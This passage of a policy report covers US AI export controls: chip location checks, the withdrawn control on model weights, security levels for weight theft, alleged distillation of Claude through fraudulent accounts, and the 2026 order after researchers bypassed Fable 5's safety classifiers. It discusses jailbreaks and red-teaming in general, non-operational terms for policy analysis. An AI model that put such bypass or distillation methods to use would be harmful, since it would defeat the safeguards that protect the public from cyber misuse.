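Under the rental rule, the company in the power-grid example had about a 30 per cent chance of getting enough computing power, and a 20 per cent chance of getting it through diversion alone. If location checks halved the chance of diversion to 10 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90), or about 21 per cent.

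The checks could also help even if they don't stop smuggling. If 8,000 chips go missing from a Malaysian data centre and the regulator notices within a month, electricity companies have a reason to hurry their repairs, though nobody can be sure who has the chips. Location reporting does not disable stolen chips, so much of its value depends on what officials do with the warning.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

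Nvidia announced monitoring software in 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its precision to that of other internet-based location services.

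Tom's Hardware observed in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that the software was a weak tool against smugglers because customers could decline it. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the service is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

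Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, so the monitored chips equal less than 2 per cent of one year's production. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it covers or what would happen to a customer that refused. BIS can use the data in audits, but Nvidia hasn't said whether it will share any at other times.

The requirement works best against a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. A buyer that plans a single large diversion can accept the software, then unplug the chips and disappear. Because the requirement is Nvidia's own policy, Nvidia can also relax it at any time.

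Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would gladly use the software if it helped customers get approval for chips, but he also worried that the growing list of checks was "vilifying an entire region". His customers had passed background checks even before BIS added Malaysia to its licence list.

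### What a mandate would do to chip and firmware plans

A manufacturer can add location checks to some existing chips by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. This is the quickest method, and probably the only one that fits the bill's one-year deadline. If the bill became law in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027. Engineers settle a chip's main features long before its release, so a new hardware requirement could more easily affect Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, or its successors than Vera Rubin Ultra, due in 2027.

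If the check is in firmware, an owner may be able to remove it by reinstalling an older version. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100 appears to have some protection against this, but that protection is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be necessary. Nvidia says that attestation, the signed proof of identity that Fleet Intelligence relies on, works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the A100s, H100s and H200s in the earlier smuggling cases would not have supported it.

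The bill allows for these limits by requiring techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. The Commerce Department might require signed location reports from Blackwell chips and audits for older ones. The March text applies when a company exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would seem not to cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner. The mandate would therefore cover more of the world's chips each year as operators replaced their hardware.

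AMD and other American designers would need an equivalent system. Nvidia has a head start because its software is already in use, and a standard modelled on Fleet Intelligence would favour it. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology had endorsed the bill. These companies know the subject, but they could also profit from the mandate.

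### Reporting a location and switching a chip off

China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It suspected that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained hidden means of access.

Days later, Nvidia published a longer argument against the "kill switch" that some American commentators had proposed building into exported chips to disable them remotely. It wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could find and use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

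That argument is strong against remote disabling and much weaker against location reporting. A chip reports its location by signing a number and sending it back, then keeps running. An attacker who broke into the reporting system could learn roughly where the chips are. A kill switch stops chips on command, so an attacker who gained control of it could turn them off. If one command stopped a million chips that rent for $2 an hour each, their owners would lose $48 million a day, and hospitals or banks that depended on the chips could suffer far more.

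*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how a chip could combine the two functions by working out its own location and restricting itself in a country under export controls. This would make an otherwise minor flaw in the timing method dangerous. Anyone who can slow a data centre's network can make its chips look farther away. If the chips only report their location, this causes a false alarm and perhaps a visit from an inspector, but if they also disable themselves automatically, an attacker could use the flaw to shut down the data centre.

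Supporters of the bill want chips only to report their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, replies to critics that location verification would only confirm a chip's approximate region, and that the bill permits no government surveillance. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, software experts agree that such checks need not weaken a chip's security. Nvidia similarly said of its own software that "there is no kill switch," in a statement to CNBC that Vietnam Star republished.

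The advocacy group argues that privacy is a lesser concern because operators already collect far more revealing data, such as each chip's power consumption, which can show when a company is training a model. The comparison is fair about the amount of data but ignores who receives it. An operator monitoring its own machines discloses nothing to outsiders, but a foreign company may reasonably object to reports about its machines reaching the US government. A design that reports only whether a chip is in a permitted region would address much of that concern.

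Chinese officials have less reason to accept such assurances. The manufacturer controls the firmware, so if it can send an update that adds a location check, it could in principle send one that disables the chip. Nvidia has open-sourced the Fleet Intelligence program, which lets customers inspect what runs on their servers but not everything inside the chip. This suspicion gives Beijing another argument for the domestic chips it already prefers. Buyers in Malaysia have fewer alternatives because Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

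The advocacy group also expects the bill to increase American exports, because BIS could approve sales to risky regions if it could check where the chips went. Rudometkin hopes for the same arrangement in Malaysia. BIS would have to loosen its licensing in return for the checks, and it has not promised to do so.

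## The AI Diffusion Rule and the control of model weights

Location checks work for chips because a chip can be in only one place, but a trained model is a file of weights, and a copy works as well as the original. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide quotas for chips and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. The licence requirement was the first US export control on weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the weight control in November 2026.

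### Country tiers and chip quotas

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Lawyers usually describe three tiers of countries, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* does. The table gives the quotas in H100s, counting each H100 as 15,832 TPP.

| Buyer | Treatment | Quota in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Companies from the US and 18 allies, in those countries | generally no licence | none |
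| Most other countries, ordinary licences | approval likely up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to twice as much | 99,800 |
| An approved data-centre company, in each such country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| China, other D:5 countries and Macau | presumption of denial | not applicable |

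Companies from the first tier could also apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in India.

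BIS set the quotas for approved data-centre companies about twelve months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced training would need. The 2027 figure implies that BIS expected leading developers to need about 320,000 H100s in late 2026. Colossus 2 had capacity equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s by then, though a developer does not have to use a whole site for one training run. If BIS underestimated the growth of the largest clusters, its quotas would have kept other countries further behind than it intended.

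### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted towards the total, but collecting and selecting the training data did not.

BIS used training operations as a stand-in for capability because, for a given design, models generally improve with more computation. It acknowledged that better measures might become available. A common estimate of the operations in pre-training is

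training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

A threshold based on computation misses models that become capable through efficient design. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and would have needed 340 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as V3, to reach the threshold in pre-training.

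An H100 working at about 40 per cent of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days. The model in the power-grid example takes a million chip-days to train. On H100s, that is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, so 4E091 would not have covered it.

BIS chose 10^26 partly because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, so a new control on them would have had little effect. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

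The threshold could also rise as published models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, reasoning that nobody would have cause to steal a model weaker than one they could download. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. A Chinese developer could therefore loosen the American control by publishing a model better than any already available.

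### Who could receive the weights

Companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies could receive covered weights without a licence and store them almost anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau, if the data centre met BIS's security conditions. Companies from other countries needed a licence, which BIS would presume to deny. An American developer could keep a copy of its weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but would probably not get a licence to give a copy to a Brazilian company.

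BIS also created a foreign direct product rule for weights, which treated a data centre abroad as a plant and its advanced chips as major components. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a large closed model on chips subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too, and sending them elsewhere could require an American licence.

BIS deliberately left two large gaps in the control. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers. It also waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the United States and the 18 allies, so a Chinese engineer employed by a California developer could work with the weights without a licence.

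### The threat that BIS described

The Bureau of Industry and Security named four kinds of harm: military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. It was particularly concerned that a model could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons.

BIS was stricter about weights than about chips for two reasons. First, developers build in safeguards against dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can remove these more easily than someone who can only send questions. Second, BIS wrote that a terrorist group that obtained the weights could have the model's full capabilities permanently, and that further copies would be hard to stop. A smuggled chip, by contrast, can do only one chip's work and eventually wears out.

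The risk of theft rises with the number of sites that store a model's weights. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance of success at each site in a year, independently of the others. With five sites, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. With twenty, it is about 33 per cent. This is the strongest argument for limiting where developers store weights, even in friendly countries.

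### Security conditions for data centres

BIS gave data centres abroad until 15 January 2026 to meet its conditions for storing covered weights. The centres had to follow the standard the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Staff had to pass background checks, and the operator was to exclude anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

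Other conditions addressed copying over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated machines, review every interface that could reach them and limit how much data each could send out. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined API.

For weights the size of V4-Pro's, 1,600 gigabytes, the six-month limit works out at

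1,600 gigabytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 100 kilobytes per second

An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the same file in less than four hours. Limits on outgoing data rely on the size of the weights, which is the only thing that makes them awkward to steal. They do little to protect a small secret such as a training method, which might fit in an email.

Data-centre companies from second-tier countries also had to explain how they would verify that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested timing replies from nearby servers, a method the Chip Security Act could now make more common.

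### Objections from industry and allies

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it. According to Jenner & Block, they wrote that the rule placed "burdensome constraints on US companies" and would push other countries towards cheap, unregulated Chinese substitutes.

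Allies objected to the tiers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, even though goods move freely within the EU. Poland, Austria and Portugal were among those left out. The European Commission said publicly that it was concerned.

The senators' warning about substitutes has proved more accurate for models than for chips. Anyone can download published Chinese models, but Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China. A buyer in Warsaw or Delhi who had used up the quota would therefore have found few Chinese chips to buy.

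Supporters thought quotas would keep most large data centres in the United States and allied countries and would make smuggling through third countries harder. All five countries that BIS singled out in its November 2026 rule had been in the second tier.

The quotas also look strict compared with what BIS later approved for China. If the 879,868 chips approved in 2026 were all H200s, they had more than 17 times the computing power of the ordinary three-year quota for a country such as Poland. Approved data-centre companies could have exceeded that quota, and few of the chips licensed for China arrived, but American policy had still changed considerably in under two years.

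### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement.

That announcement did not repeal the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared two versions of the press release, which differed on whether the Commerce Department had "announced" or "initiated" a rescission. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

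BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. On 12 May, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

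BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a licence exception for companies that make and store chips, as well as the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The weight control had been in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

The US control list no longer has an entry specific to model weights. Exporters of any item still need licences for certain restricted uses and for dealings with many blacklisted companies. The government can also act against a single developer by letter, as it did in June 2026 in a dispute over access to two models.

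### Theft and RAND's five security levels

A licence requirement restricts which customers a developer can give weights to, but it does not directly affect thieves. 4E091 would have protected against theft mainly through its storage conditions, which applied only abroad. A developer that kept all its weights in the United States would have had no new security duties under it.

The best-known scale for rating protection against the theft of model weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

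| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateur | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | skilled individual, with little specific interest in the target | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | criminal group or insider | up to $1 million |
| 4 | leading state agency, routine operation | up to $10 million |
| 5 | one of the most capable states, top-priority operation | up to $1 billion |

The gap between the upper levels is large. An attacker at level 5 may have a thousand people and several years, and may have planted weaknesses in equipment before the developer bought it. RAND thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

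Developers have promised less than that. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted protections that it said should withstand most attackers, including organised criminals, but it excluded sophisticated state operations and some insiders. These protections are close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in its 2025 safety framework, recommending level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research and lower levels for several less capable types.

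These promises changed how developers work. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights and required a second person to approve sensitive access. Such measures cost money and slow research, since engineers can no longer freely copy a model to try something out. The developers adopted them under their own safety policies, while BIS had abandoned its conditions eight months before data centres would have had to meet them.

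The attacker in the power-grid example is backed by an intelligence service, so it belongs at level 4 or 5. Defences at level 3 might delay it but cannot be relied on to stop it. If it stole a finished model of V4-Pro's size, twelve H200s would have enough memory to run a copy. The attacker would no longer need the million chip-days that the chip controls make hard to obtain.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

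A developer can also learn from a rival's model without taking the weights. In distillation, it collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. American developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

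| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, tool use and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

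Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from technical records, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It did not publish those records. It also competes with the three developers and has long supported export controls, so it benefits if people believe the account. Still, the detail about MiniMax's timing is hard to explain as ordinary use.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had replied to a similar accusation from OpenAI in September 2025, in material published with an article in *Nature*. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data contained many of them. That reply does not address the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described later.

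Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute in a longer argument over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Critics therefore saw some irony in its complaint. The stronger part of Anthropic's case is the complaint about false identities and broken terms of service, because it doesn't depend on who owns the answers.

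In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He said the government would share information with American developers and consider ways to hold those responsible to account. China's embassy in Washington rejected the charge.

### How much distillation can replace

Anthropic argued that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are, because observers credit Chinese developers with progress that came partly from American models. It added that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, which strengthens the case for restricting them.

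A rough calculation supports the first claim better than the second. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the three campaigns collected about 16.5 billion tokens. At $25 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price in April 2026, those answers would cost about $410,000. Training a model like V4-Pro on them once would take about 140 H100-days, or less than five hours on the 757 H100s that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Even if the answers were ten times as long, the training would take less than two days.

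Chips matter more when a developer uses the stronger model to write or grade problems for reinforcement learning, because the developer's own model must then attempt each problem many times. Chips also matter for pre-training. The 16.5 billion tokens are about 0.1% of V3's training data, so a developer still has to train a good model before distillation can improve it.

DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 of the exchanges with Claude, under one per cent of the total. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek owes its position to Anthropic, although some of those exchanges may have been unusually valuable, and DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models. The claim is more plausible for MiniMax, which had almost 90 times as many exchanges.

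The weight control would not have stopped any of this, because BIS did not restrict API access. Its limits on outgoing data were meant to stop someone from copying the weights, while sending answers to paying customers is an API's normal function.

Developers have responded mainly by restricting whom they serve. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024. Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese entities. After the 2026 campaigns, Anthropic tightened checks on the accounts that distillers had exploited most, which were those it offers to students, security researchers and start-ups. It also began work on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

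These checks can also flag honest users by mistake. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a check flags 90 per cent of distillers and 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and repetitive requests. The three developers could still return through new resellers, at a higher price.

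### Published weights

The EAR do not apply to most information that its owner has published. BIS followed this principle when it exempted open-weight models from 4E091. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies and safety researchers depended on them, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

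BIS could have tried to require American developers to get a licence before publishing a model, though such a rule would raise questions about free speech. Regulators cannot recall weights after publication, because thousands of people may have copies, many outside American jurisdiction, and each can make more. Publication also offered a way around 4E091, since a developer that faced a presumption of denial for sending its weights to a Brazilian company could publish them without a licence.

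In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American closed models. A later section covers official evaluations of this gap. Because 4E091 exempted closed models that were no better than the best published one, a lag of some months would have limited the control to models released within roughly that period. It could have delayed the spread of the newest capabilities, perhaps long enough to repair software flaws, but not for years.

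Open release also limits what chip controls can do. In the power-grid example, the company had about a 30 per cent chance of getting enough computing power after the rental rule. Suppose it also has a 5 per cent chance of stealing a suitable model, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone publishes one. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70), or 53 per cent. Even if chip controls kept the company from getting enough computing power to train a model, the chance would still be 34 per cent. The company would need some chips to run the model, but far fewer than to train it.

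The electricity companies could download the same model and use it to find their own flaws, so publication helps defenders as well. Whether they benefit as much as attackers depends on how quickly they can repair what they find, since an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

Chinese developers have their own reasons to publish model weights. Foreign customers may not want to send data to servers in China, and a developer short of chips could not serve them all. With open weights, customers can run the models on their own hardware. Chip controls may therefore have made open release more attractive to Chinese companies, although Alibaba was publishing models before the shortage became severe.

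Some American plans have moved toward publishing model weights and others away from it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, partly so that the world would not rely on Chinese ones. The following month OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. It had postponed the release for more safety tests because it could not withdraw the weights afterwards. Its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Meta, which had published its earlier Llama models, said that summer that it would be more careful about what it released.

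## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer can let people worldwide use a model over the internet while keeping its weights on its own servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this kind of access by ordering Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

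### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5 only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

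Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block answers that could help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. This leaves a safety margin, because a user who gets past the classifiers will usually only get an answer to one of those harmless requests.

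A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had warned at the launch that people would probably find narrow ones.

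### From launch to withdrawal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access; Anthropic disables both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
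| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. It required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

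The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept its other models running.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that his letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. For the next four days, the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5. This makes sense if the Commerce Department was judging users as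 well as models, since it knew who the listed organisations were but could not know who would use Fable 5.

### Two accounts of the risk

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic agree on that but disagree about how dangerous the bypass was.

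David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. InfoQ (2026) quotes him as wanting Anthropic to repair the fault and Fable to return "as soon as possible".

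Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, though the company had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order.

Anthropic's second account, on 30 June, was more detailed. It reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the company had not mentioned on 12 June. But Anthropic had since tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open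 letter that called the threat overstated.

The government has not published a comparable analysis. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have held that view and still thought the gap needed fixing, but that view doesn't fit easily with the description of a cyber weapon.

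Anthropic has the stronger argument about the reported flaws themselves. It named the models it had tested, and Amazon and the government could repeat the tests. Withdrawing Fable 5 could do little to stop attackers from finding flaws that a Chinese model also finds.

The government has a better argument, which is that even a minor bypass of Fable 5 might be alarming as a sign that a serious one was possible. Someone who defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would get Mythos 5, a much more serious outcome than getting the weak model behind Haiku 4.5's safeguards.

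How alarming a narrow jailbreak is depends on how often well-protected models also have one. Suppose officials thought there was a 5 per cent chance that Fable 5 had an undiscovered universal jailbreak. Suppose also that testers would find a narrow jailbreak within days in 95 per cent of models with a universal one and in 80 per cent of models without. Finding a narrow jailbreak would then raise the chance of a universal one only to about 6 per cent. Officials would have had reason to demand a quick repair, but these figures would hardly justify withdrawing a model they had been willing to see released three days earlier.

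The order was also a poor fit for the danger it addressed, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied and still left the jailbreak available to every American user. The order kept Americans from using the jailbreak only because Anthropic had no practical way to comply except to shut the models down.

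### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is told and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often, so the restored product is slightly less useful than before.

In withdrawing the order, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic. It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement went further, promising the following:

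- designated officials will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint research
- Anthropic will work with other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice or hearing. For this reason, Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion in its lawsuit, calls the outcome a ceasefire. The firm's clients have an interest in clearer rules, but the letter's wording supports that description.

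Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would have made the dispute more specific but would not have settled it, since Sacks would presumably have scored the finding differently.

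### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter that relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this an odd basis for an order against all foreign nationals. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would serve. The section's list of countries also does not obviously explain why the order would cover, for instance, a Canadian engineer in Toronto.

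The second provision is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Two House members from each party questioned its use in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act's next paragraph requires before the department identifies an emerging technology, and whether officials had judged other models by the same standard.

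No interagency review took place, and Kessler testified in July that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. That is BIS's practice under its regulations, but it does not establish that the Commerce Department could use the Act's power over emerging technologies without the notice process.

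Anthropic might also have had a defence under section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the EAR. The essay calls this plausible. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them received a copy. A court would have to decide whether a service can be "disseminated" in the same sense as a program that anyone can download.

### Weights, answers and use

Suppose the engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. Her request goes to a server in the United States, where the model writes the summary, and the server sends it back to her. The Commerce Department can apply export controls to this exchange only if something in it counts as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that might.

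| What the foreign person gets | Case for calling it an export | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | strong | foreign employees who handle them |
| Answers with controlled technical content | arguable | foreign users who ask for such content |
| Use of the model | weak | every foreign user |

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. A developer that sent them abroad, or gave them to a foreign employee in California, would be transferring a working model. But the engineer never receives the weights, so a control on them would not affect her and would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that this could be counterproductive, because the company might need those researchers to fix the fault that worried the government.

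The argument that a model's answers may be controlled rests on the EAR's definition of technology, which covers information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building that software, the instructions might be controlled technology, but a summary of a contract would not be.

Rozenshtein suggests that the department could defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend again on the factual dispute about the safeguards. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers or identifying the controlled items they might help to make. It adds that an answer nobody has requested does not yet exist, so a foreign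 user has at most potential access to it, which BIS does not count as release.

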